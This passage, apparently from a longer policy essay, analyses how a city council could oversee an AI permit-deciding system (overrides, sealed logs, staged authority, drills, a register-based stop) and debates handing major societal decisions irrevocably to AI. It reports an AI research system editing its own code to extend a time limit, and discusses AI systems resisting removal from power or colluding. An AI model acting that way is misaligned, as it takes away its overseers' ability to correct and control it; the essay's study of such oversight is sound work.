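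Mihov and Sibert (2002) explain in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* that Lohmann showed that a central bank the government can override, at a penalty, does better than a fully independent bank, whether that independent bank is strict or shares the public's preferences. But the result holds only if the government chooses exactly how strict the bank is and how large the penalty is. Mihov and Sibert also doubt that anyone can define a crisis precisely enough. The British Treasury may instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances", and a government that wants a boom before an election could stretch that phrase.

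Unlike a central bank, a permit model in a fixed version doesn't soften its verdicts to avoid an override, so the council would have to face the consequences of overriding it every time. But a successor trained by the supplier on the council's past overrides might learn to predict them. The donor could then get his extension without anyone voting for it or facing any consequences. The council should keep records of overrides out of the training data unless an independent panel has agreed with the overrides.

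An example with invented figures shows how restricting overrides can reduce errors. The system again gets 16 of 200 verdicts wrong. If councillors can override freely, they fix 12 of these but overturn 30 correct verdicts, many as favours. That leaves 34 errors, more than twice as many as with no overrides. Now suppose an override needs eight of the 11 votes, published reasons and a payment to the losing side for its wasted costs. Councillors then fix only six wrong verdicts but overturn only two correct ones, leaving 12 errors.

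| | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Errors left | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Free override | 12 | 30 | 34 | 42 |
| Costly override | 6 | 2 | 12 | 8 |

The price helps here because it deters 28 bad overrides and only six good ones. Managers and judges did poorly with free overrides, so it is reasonable to expect some effect of this kind, but a fine alone might not produce it. Councillors may care more about a favour to the donor than about a stranger's flooded basement, and then a fine would deter the correction but not the favour. Having to publish reasons deters bad overrides more selectively, because councillors would be embarrassed to explain a favour but not a withdrawn map. The payment can also compensate people who relied on the council. If it covers the $8,000 that the Mill Lane homeowner spent on drawings, she risks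 less by trusting the council. But it comes out of public money, so councillors may not feel it much.

Geraats finds that a government is less likely to overrule the bank when it can't see the economic data behind the bank's decision, because it can't tell whether the bank is being stubborn or knows something. By the same logic, councillors would override less if the system gave no reasons, but then the Weir Street resident couldn't have discovered which map it used. Secrecy deters overrides that correct mistakes as well as those that do favours, so a council that wants to find its mistakes needs to discourage overrides with a penalty instead.

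### Frozen versions and sealed logs

Freezing a system means keeping everything that affects its verdicts unchanged, including the model version, its instructions and the documents it can search. A sealed log records the inputs and output for each verdict. One way to seal a record is to compute its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character, and give the hash to someone outside the council. If an official later swaps the flood map in a file, the file's new hash won't match the one held outside.

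*The Algorithmic Arbitrator*, a 2026 article in the Journal of International Arbitration, proposes letting AI decide disputes alone only in pilots for highly structured, low-value disputes that arise in large numbers. The parties would have to consent explicitly, and a person would have to check that the process was lawful and fair. The arbitration would also have to produce a dossier listing the tools and versions used, the hashes, any exceptions and the limits on what the system can explain. A court could use the dossier to apply the existing grounds for refusing an award without deciding the case again.

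This would help the homeowner who suspects that somebody altered the system's instructions in the week before her verdict. She could ask for the dossier and compare its hashes with those the outsider holds. But according to the article, sealed records reveal tampering with recorded steps and don't guarantee that the verdict was correct or that the log is complete. If the supplier leaves a step out, the seal on everything else stays intact. The council can reduce this risk by recording on its own computers what it sends to the system and what it receives, instead of relying on the supplier's log.

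### Letting a successor take over

Freezing a system also preserves its faults, so the council needs a separate way to replace it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes one for government agencies, a "material-model-change trigger". It would specify which updates to an AI system amount to amending the rule the system applies, and the agency would have to put those updates through a new public procedure. Caputo would also have courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems against set standards, which would give agencies a reason to pay for the audits.

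The council could give this trigger a numerical threshold by running the successor on 200 old files. If more than ten verdicts changed, outside planners would review the changes and the council would vote. The changes might all be improvements, but the vote would ensure that people had seen them before they affected residents.

The mix of cases in the 200 files matters more than their number. Suppose a successor misreads the flood risk in 30% of basement flats. If the test includes only three basement flats, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that it will miss the problem. With 12, the chance falls to about 1%. A random sample of past cases would contain few of the rarer kinds, so the council should add more of them.

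The supplier wants to pass the test, and if it has seen the files it can tune the model to them. The city auditor could keep the files secret and replace some each year. Any resident should be able to ask the auditor to add a kind of case, since residents will often notice a fault before the council does. Dropping the test should require a public vote, because otherwise a council in a hurry for a cheaper model would skip it.

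### Authority in stages

An institution can give an AI system authority gradually, as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a sample every week.

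If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 patients include no such mistake. For 500 patients, the chance is below 1%. So the first stage can reveal only common faults, and the later reviews are needed to find rarer ones. These figures assume that the physician notices every mistake, which is optimistic when the physician is reading a finished prescription.

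In an earlier Utah pilot, a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a sample of about 10%. Counting by class is sensible, because success with blood-pressure pills is weak evidence of success with antidepressants. With a 10% sample, an average of nine faulty renewals would go out unchecked before a reviewer saw one.

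The Utah numbers don't suit a permit office. A council with 200 disputed permits a year would take six months to reach the 100th and two and a half years to reach the 500th. Also, reviewing a verdict afterwards helps a patient, who can stop using a cream, but it may be too late for a neighbour whose kitchen has already lost its light to a new building.

Doctronic also lets patients and pharmacists ask for a human physician at any time, a safeguard that is even harder to copy. Nobody loses when a patient asks for a doctor, but a permit dispute has two sides, and each would ask for whichever decider, human or AI, it expected to rule in its favor.

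The Doctronic pilot also shows why it matters who can stop a system. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), who had learned about the pilot late, wrote to the state recommending its immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. It also noted that the board only advises, and that the state's AI office can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks.

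The refusal was defensible at that stage. But the office that runs the programme also decides whether to stop it, and it relies on monthly reports from the company. Even without corruption, the office may be reluctant to cancel a pilot, because doing so means admitting that it approved the wrong one.

Nolla also has some control over revision. Its 12-month agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires every party to sign any change to the safety protocol. A council should keep the power to tighten its own checks without the supplier's consent.

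Utah makes it hard to start a pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can grant an agreement only if the agency that regulates the industry joins. The opposite rule would suit stopping a system: any one of several people could suspend it, but two would have to agree to restart it. A company would then have to capture all of them to keep a faulty system running.

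Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft Utah law of November 2026 under which "meaningful review" requires a licensed provider to evaluate each output for the particular patient before it reaches them. Checking a weekly sample of prescriptions would not meet that requirement, even for the prescriptions in the sample, because they have already gone out.

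### A way out that still works

The council should insist on a contract that lets it leave without an exit fee, but the fee is often the smallest part of the cost of leaving. According to Tran, leaving a cloud provider can involve rewriting applications, moving large datasets, replacing login and monitoring services, rebuilding customised models and retraining staff.

The city can reduce some of that cost by storing every application, verdict, reason and test file on its own computers, in a format that other software can read. A new supplier or a human planner could then start from those records, and an auditor could examine them without the supplier's permission. The copy needs to be tested, because a backup that no one has opened for three years may lack the drawings.

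Regular drills would expose such gaps. For two weeks each quarter, the council could switch the system off and have officers decide every new dispute from the city's own copy of the files. At about four cases a week, they would decide around 30 a year. A drill tests the officers' judgment and the rest of the service, including whether logins work and documents are missing. The auditor should choose the weeks and not announce them in advance. Otherwise managers will pick quiet weeks, and the donor will time his application for a week when his friends in the planning office are deciding.

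Drills alone don't keep enough officers to replace the system. If one officer can decide 50 disputed permits a year, the drills take her about seven months, but replacing the system would take four officers. The council could agree with neighbouring counties to lend planners in an emergency. That would work if one council's system failed, but not if all the councils used the same model and had to switch it off on the same day.

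A majority of councillors should be able to end the arrangement. The supplier will lobby them to stay, as will developers who have bought land based on the verdicts they expect from the AI. The donor who has just lost will lobby them to leave, but leaving won't help his current application for an extension if it affects only applications filed later.

### A stop that bypasses the system

A stop power lets somebody halt new verdicts at once when the council can't wait for a vote, but it mustn't depend on the AI system obeying an instruction. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, a research system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

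In the permit office, the safest place for the stop is the city's register. The register would accept a verdict only if the city's own list, which the AI system can't edit, still showed the system as authorised. To stop the system, a clerk would remove it from the list. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) describes a similar control for payments. At the moment the bank commits the money, it checks whether the AI system still has authority, even if the payment passed every check earlier. In the paper's constructed cases, software that reused the earlier check released payments in 23 of 123 histories where a fresh check blocked them.

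There must also be time to use the stop. Kurz and colleagues add up the time it takes to detect a problem, notify someone, assess it and stop the action, and require the total to fit within the time available before the commitment. Suppose the council needs three days to notice a fault, one to notify the auditor, five to assess it and one to act. Those ten days fit within a four-week wait before an approval takes effect, but not if the system enters the approval in the register at midnight and the owner starts demolition at eight that morning.

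Passi and Singh, who observed scientists working with AI agents in a biology laboratory, argue that people can intervene only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Without those conditions, the person holding the stop button is mostly there to take the blame. Passi and Singh add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. The council's auditor would therefore need access to the logs, help from a planner and protection from dismissal for a stop that proves unnecessary.

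What happens when nobody responds also matters. In the design by Kurz and colleagues, if a deadline is missed, a held payment goes to someone more senior and is never approved automatically. If the auditor suspends the permit system and the council then deadlocks 5–5, the same principle would keep the system off, and the officers would continue to decide. This gives the auditor a lot of power, so the suspension should affect only new verdicts, and the auditor should have no say in who decides the waiting cases.

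### A design for the permit office

The council could combine these mechanisms as follows, provided that the legislature has authorised the scheme.

For the first 50 disputes of each main type, the system's answer is not binding, and officers decide without seeing it. After that, its verdicts are binding. Outside planners check every binding verdict for a year and about 50 a year from then on, to find faults in the system and not to reopen the cases.

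Either side has four weeks to appeal. If an official body confirms that the verdict relied on a false or withdrawn document, one outside planner can correct the verdict. Every other appeal goes to the mixed panel, which has four weeks to decide. Refusals bind in the meantime, but approvals take effect only when the process ends. Councillors then have two weeks to override the outcome if they accept the consequence described above.

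If the checks reveal a fault affecting many cases, the council reruns all of those cases. People the system wrongly refused can reapply for free. The council reopens wrong approvals only where building hasn't started.

Each safeguard somewhat reduces credibility, which here means an applicant's confidence that a verdict will stand. The figures reuse the invented example and assume that each year, after appeals, councillors correct one more wrong verdict and overturn one right one.

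| Safeguard | Who can trigger it | Cost to credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Advice-only stage | Automatic | No binding verdicts for months, longer for rare types |
| Appeal | Applicant or affected neighbour | About 11 of 200 verdicts change, within eight weeks |
| Costly override | Eight of 11 councillors | About 2 of 200 change, within two more weeks |
| Frozen version and sealed log | Anyone may inspect their own case | None; it makes verdicts more predictable |
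| New version | Auditor tests, council votes if many verdicts change | Forecasts based on old verdicts become less reliable |
| Reopening a class of cases | Auditor or appeal panel | Rare, but unbuilt approvals are at risk |
| Stop | Auditor or head of the appeal panel; a council majority and the auditor restart | Waiting applicants face a different decider |
| Exit | Majority of councillors | None for applications already filed |
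| Drills | Auditor, without notice | About 30 applicants a year get an officer instead |

Appeals reduce the 16 errors to about eight, and the two overrides cancel out because one corrects a mistake and the other causes one. On these numbers, the override is worth keeping only if the mistake it corrects is much worse than the one it causes, such as a wrongful demolition that no one else has caught. A council that doubts this should drop the override, which would also mean councillors no longer get phone calls from the donor.

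About 13 of the 200 verdicts change, compared with 42 under free overrides, and nearly all of the 13 change within ten weeks. A homeowner who waits that long before hiring a builder can rely on her approval almost completely. For most applicants, the main drawback of the safeguards is therefore delay rather than uncertainty. A council that wanted faster verdicts could let garage approvals take effect immediately, since an owner can take a garage down again.

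The design is most vulnerable to a finance committee, which could disable the drills, the outside checks and the appeal panel by cutting their budgets, without repealing them. Kurz and colleagues allow an AI system to act under human monitoring only while someone with the power to stop it is available. The council could apply the same rule by barring new verdicts from its register in any month when the auditor's post was vacant, the panel had no members or the last drill was overdue. Councillors who cut funding for the safeguards would then have to give up the system too.

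## Should the largest decisions ever be handed over irrevocably?

A city council that regrets obeying an AI system can ask the state legislature to release it. If a whole society handed its largest decisions to AI, such as whether to fight a war or who may own resources in space, there would be no higher body to ask. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should hand over most high-stakes decisions anyway, once AI systems have passed a demanding set of tests. (Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about ethics.)

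### The case for handoff

The essay, published in June 2026, predicts that AI will surpass people in virtue, intellect and speed. Developers can aim for compassion and honesty when they train an AI system, whereas evolution produced both in humans without aiming for either. Greater intelligence would help with problems such as dividing distant resources without wasting most of them on competition. If technology changes very quickly, some threats may require a response faster than any person could give. Himmelreich's case for deferring to AI concerned individual decision makers, but the essay's case covers society as a whole.

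Bentham's Bulldog wants the largest decisions to go to AI systems that think carefully about moral questions and change their minds when they meet a better argument, rather than to systems that preserve today's values. Past societies routinely launched needless wars and tortured prisoners, so present society is probably making grave moral mistakes too, and an AI system that faithfully kept its values would also keep those mistakes.

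Before handing over the largest decisions irrevocably, people would need strong evidence that the AI systems are aligned, meaning here that they aren't secretly pursuing aims of their own. The systems should also have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and no wish to make their current values permanent. Philosophers could judge whether the systems reason about ethics better than the best humans do. The systems should make smaller decisions well, such as those involved in running a company, and then advise people on large ones for a while before taking over. The essay accepts that current systems are not coherent enough.

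Much of the argument depends on a guess about how much value is at stake. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a future without handoff would have less than a tenth of the value of one in which AI found a good compromise between reasonable moral views. Suppose the future without handoff is worth 1, the compromise is worth 10 and a failed handoff is worth 0. Handing off would then be better on average even with an 89% chance of failure. But a failure could be far worse than 0, and waiting could be worthwhile even on these figures. If ten years of testing cut the chance of failure from 50% to 10%, the average value of handing off would rise from 5 to 9.

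### A veto over the grandmaster

Bentham's Bulldog argues against the compromise of letting AI propose and people veto, on the grounds that giving a complete amateur a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would not improve his play. Teams of people and chess engines once beat stronger engines playing alone, but they no longer do.

The comparison holds only if mistakes cause about the same damage in both directions. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 large decisions and gets 990 right, and a person with a veto correctly judges 80% of both the right and the wrong ones. She blocks eight of the ten wrong decisions, but also 198 of the right ones. The veto is harmful unless a wrong decision does more than about 25 times as much damage as blocking a right one. Wrongly releasing an engineered organism or starting a war could easily do that much damage. Chess also has an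 agreed definition of winning, and a player has to move, whereas a government can often leave things as they are.

A stronger argument from Bentham's Bulldog is that people would veto the advice they most disliked, including advice to correct moral errors they didn't want to give up. For example, if AI recommended costly action to reduce the suffering of wild animals, most people would probably ignore it. This is plausible, but a system whose values had gone wrong would also give advice that people found repellent, so they could not tell a moral discovery from a malfunction by how much it shocked them. The system's success at running a company would also be weak evidence that its moral advice was right, because a moral discovery can't be measured the way a company's results can.

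### Is human control a commitment too?

Many people object that a handoff might make the AI's values permanent. Bentham's Bulldog replies that leaving power with people can also be permanent, because people have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. Anyone who demands certainty before an irreversible step should therefore demand the same certainty before leaving humans in control.

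It is usually easier to hand power over later than to get it back. If people keep governing, they can still hand power to AI systems in 2050, but once they have done so, they can reverse the decision only if the AI systems let them. Waiting also has a risk, because a dictator could use the delay to become impossible to remove, perhaps with the kind of AI enforcement that *AGI and Lock-in* describes.

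The essay recommends that an early handoff include a legal process for taking power back, comparable to a constitutional convention. Suppose a law restores human government within a year if 60% of voters ask for it in a referendum. If AI systems already ran the institutions, they would answer voters' questions about what would happen next, count the ballots and direct the police who must obey the new government. The people who won the vote would then have to govern, although few of them would have had any practice.

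This process could work if the systems were willing to give up power. It would let people correct an honest mistake, such as well-meaning systems underestimating how much people would mind being governed by machines. It would do little against systems that wanted to stay in charge. They might not have to break the law, since persuading just over 40% of voters would be enough. People could guard against this by continuing to run the vote count, the courts and part of the police, but then they would not have handed over those institutions.

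The form of the handoff also matters. A Forethought podcast with the essay's author covers elected AI representatives, political rights for digital minds (AI systems that may be conscious) and a gradual loss of human influence. The essay presents political rights as one of the more promising routes, because digital minds could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. But this would conflict with a right to take power back. If digital minds could vote in the referendum, people would be outvoted, and if they couldn't, taking power back would mean disenfranchising most of the electorate. A society that wanted to keep the option would have to resolve this conflict before granting the rights.

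### Handing over decisions, handing over trust

People hand over decisions by letting AI systems make them or by approving whatever the systems recommend. This is different from handing over trust, which means putting the systems in a position to seize control.

The same difference arises in hiring. Suppose a charity's board appoints a chief executive who is scrupulously honest and would leave the day it asked her to. She may still take the charity in a direction the board dislikes, but it can replace her. Another candidate shares the board's aims exactly but insists on sole control of the bank accounts and the membership list. If the board appoints him and has misjudged him, it may be unable to dismiss him.

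People can therefore undo a handoff of decisions alone, at least while they remember how to decide, but they can undo a handoff of trust only if the systems cooperate. Governments could easily focus on the wrong one. They might insist that an official sign every hospital budget, yet let AI systems run their own data centres and design their successors because rivals were doing so. The signatures would reassure the public, even though the government had already taken the step that was hard to reverse.

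Events might slow down after a handoff, although people often assume they would speed up. AI systems that shared human values would have reason to fear rapid progress, since their own successors might not share those values. They might also be better than governments at negotiating a joint slowdown, especially if each side could inspect the other's systems. If so, the argument from speed would support only a temporary handoff, because people would again have time to make decisions themselves. The systems might even hand power back on their own initiative. All of this is uncertain, and events could instead move much faster.

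### Redwood Research's narrower plan

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a more limited handoff. It mainly considers what developers should do if they have to act in a rush. AI systems would take over safety research, strategy and defence against urgent dangers, such as engineered diseases or another developer's misaligned AI. People would keep the long-run choices that depend on values, including how to govern the Earth and what to do with resources in space. The systems would remain corrigible, meaning they would accept correction from a chosen group of people or from an institution that people ultimately run.

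The systems would also build their own successors, so the plan depends on whether each generation is at least as trustworthy as the one before. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which systems that start out good enough make their successors more aligned and wiser. If each new generation has a 5% chance of going wrong, the chance that none of the first ten does is about 60%. If the risk instead starts at 5% and halves with each generation, that chance is about 90%. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but unsure how hard it would be to reach.

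For similar reasons, it would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. Weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee, and they could still work more than 30 times as fast as people.

The plan hands over fewer decisions than Bentham's Bulldog would, but it places almost as much trust in AI systems. Redwood Research defines full deference as a state in which people no longer have control and would be in trouble if the systems were badly misaligned. It warns that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and would much rather have more time, but it thinks deference may be the best option left if nobody can get that time.

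Urgent risks would also be hard to separate from long-run values. Redwood Research suggests the systems might gain time by coordinating with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them. Sabotaging a rival country's AI programme might count as managing an urgent risk, but it could also decide which country's values shape the next century.

Bentham's Bulldog would object that Redwood Research leaves people in charge of the questions they are likely to get wrong. But many of those questions can wait. According to the essay, distant resources in space would take a very long time to reach, so nobody needs to decide soon how to use them. How to treat digital minds is harder to postpone, because companies could create large numbers of them before anyone settles the question. Redwood Research's approach is therefore most convincing where delay does little harm.

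### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

If AI decides better than people do, people can follow it for as long as that remains true, so better decisions alone don't justify making a handoff irrevocable. One possible reason to make it irrevocable is that people might give in to pressure and take power back just when the AI's advice was right but unpopular. Another is that a commitment might be more credible if it can't be revoked.

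*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a way for states to make promises that other states can believe. A state's AI agents would follow its orders except where an order would breach a particular treaty. Suppose two countries agree not to attack each other's power grids, and in a later crisis a general in one orders an AI agent to shut down the other's grid. The agent checks the order against the treaty. If the treaty's wording is unclear, it can consult other rules of international law or a tribunal's earlier rulings. It then estimates how likely the action is to breach the treaty, and refuses if that likelihood is higher than the treaty allows.

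Human officers sometimes refuse unlawful orders too, or tell a newspaper about them. An agent loyal only to its state would probably do neither. The article cites experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. A state's promises could become less believable as it replaces officials with such agents. Treaty-following agents would reverse this, because the other country would no longer have to trust every future general. It would instead have to verify, and keep verifying, that the agents were built to refuse orders that violate the treaty.

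That would be difficult, because a state could run unrestricted agents in a hidden data centre, give the job to people, or replace its agents with a new version that no longer followed the treaty. The agents could prevent such a replacement if they controlled the development of their successors, but the article doubts that most states would accept that, and it would be dangerous if the agents were misaligned. The article also considers today's agents too unreliable for the scheme.

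Refusing orders works better for enforcing bans than for enforcing duties. An agent can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, but a country's promise to share its wealth from AI requires somebody to make payments. The article suggests that its framework could make promises of the second kind "nearly irrevocable". For that, the agents that run the treasury would have to make the payments even when a later government told them to stop.

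Every treaty has unclear passages that someone has to interpret. Agents could apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires interpreters to read the words in good faith, in their ordinary meaning and context, and in light of the treaty's purpose. They should also consider how the parties have applied the treaty since signing it, but an opponent could fake evidence of this. The article describes a network that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. Even without interference, each country's agents might choose whichever defensible reading suited their side.

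The countries could instead write their own rules of interpretation and appoint a human tribunal whose rulings the agents would follow. The tribunal could also decide hypothetical cases in advance. This would keep the final say with people and let the agents' reading of the treaty develop over time. But the tribunal's rulings could stray so far from what the countries had intended that the countries left the treaty.

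*Treaty-Following AI* expects these treaties to contain ordinary withdrawal clauses but doesn't settle when a country should be allowed to leave. If the general's government can withdraw overnight, an agent that refused an order may obey it the next day. A year's notice would give the other country time to prepare its defences. The agents should also check with the tribunal or the treaty's official keeper that the treaty has ended, because their own government could otherwise release them with a false message. With those safeguards, the commitment could be very firm in a crisis and still reversible over several years.

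### Bargains that can't wait

Suppose two sisters know their aunt has left her $1 million house to one of them, but don't know which. Before anyone reads the will, both may be glad to agree to split the value of the house. Afterwards, the sister who inherited it has no selfish reason to agree. Insurance works the same way, since nobody will insure a house against a fire that has already happened.

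*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to the United States and China. Each country starts with 10 units of resources and has an even chance of gaining a decisive lead in AI. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would keep 1. Suppose both value each tenfold increase equally, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is two tenfold steps from both 1 and 10,000. An even split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

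The bargain gets harder to reach as the likely winner becomes clearer. A country will reject an even split once its chance of winning passes about 92%. At 95%, for example, the gamble is worth about 6,310 units to it (10,000 to the power of 0.95), which is more than an even split would give it. A less equal deal may still be available, but the weaker country's share keeps shrinking as its chances fall.

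The result also depends on both countries agreeing on the odds. If each believed it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no deal would be possible. Their attitudes to risk matter too. A country that cared only about its average number of units would value the gamble at 5,000.5, slightly more than the even split. National leaders are often overconfident and sometimes reckless, so they may never make a bargain that is excellent in theory.

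If the countries did agree, the winner would later have a strong reason to break its word. One reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objects that powerful parties have often done so. The longer paper suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace and punish small breaches early, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the deal. That force would need to be strong enough to defeat either country, so both would have to place enormous trust in it.

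A deal with an expiry date would be safer, and there is some precedent for one. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one country is much stronger when the deal expires, it will demand better terms, so both may race to be the stronger one. Much of the benefit of agreeing early would then disappear. This is the best argument for an irrevocable commitment, because a right to renegotiate would remove the protection each side had made concessions to get.

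The paper also discusses private bargains, including bets on moral questions. Suppose one donor would do far more with her money if objective moral truths exist, while another would give the same either way. They could agree to let a future AI model decide whether such truths exist, with money going to the first donor if they do and to the second if they don't. They would settle the wording of the question, the date and the tests the model must pass, but they would still be promising to accept the answer of a model that nobody has built.

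People may also make such bargains foolishly. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Many sold them almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* therefore suggests limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10% of their future resources. It also suggests cancelling deals that were unwise given what the parties could have known when they made them, which is different from cancelling a deal because one side lost. The sister who inherits the house may regret her promise, but it was sensible when she made it, and it would have been worthless if her regret could cancel it.

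### People who never agreed

The strongest moral objection to all these plans is that they bind people who have not consented. Democracy gives citizens a say in how they are governed, and good decisions by someone else don't replace that. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand most decisions to elected representatives and that children have no vote, and also suggests that democracy may be valuable only for its results. As a compromise, people could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with everything beyond it.

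These examples support a handoff that people can revoke, because voters can dismiss their representatives and children grow up and get the vote. An irrevocable handoff would be more like electing a parliament that voters could never dismiss.

An irrevocable handoff might also give power to whoever controls the AI. A reader of Forethought's newsletter points out that companies and governments can rewrite AI systems in ways that nobody can rewrite a person, so they could use a handoff to capture every institution in society. To prevent this, the essay proposes requiring the leading models of several companies to agree on a plan, with investigators checking for collusion. This would make it harder for one company to take over secretly, but it would help less if the companies acted together or their models shared the same mistake.

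People not yet born have no say in this decision, and Jefferson would have denied that the living could bind them. A defender of handoff could reply that today's choices will affect them either way, and that AI systems open to new values might leave them more freedom than rigid human institutions would. Bentham's Bulldog argues that most future minds will probably be digital, and that a world under human control might neglect or abuse them. This is a serious concern if such minds can suffer, but it's a better argument for protecting them than for handing over power, since a society can ban cruelty to beings that don't govern it. The number of digital minds that ever exist will also depend on what the AI systems decide after a handoff, so we can't use their numbers to decide whether the handoff was legitimate.

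The bargain between the United States and China has a similar problem, because an even split of all 10,000 units leaves nothing for any other country or for anyone who wants to live differently later. Its defenders say that it makes both sides better off and hurts nobody else, and that two powers with different values are better than one. But if each country took only 2,000 units and left 6,000 for others to claim, each would still have twenty times what the gamble was worth to it. They could make the limit on their own shares irrevocable and let later generations decide how to use the rest.
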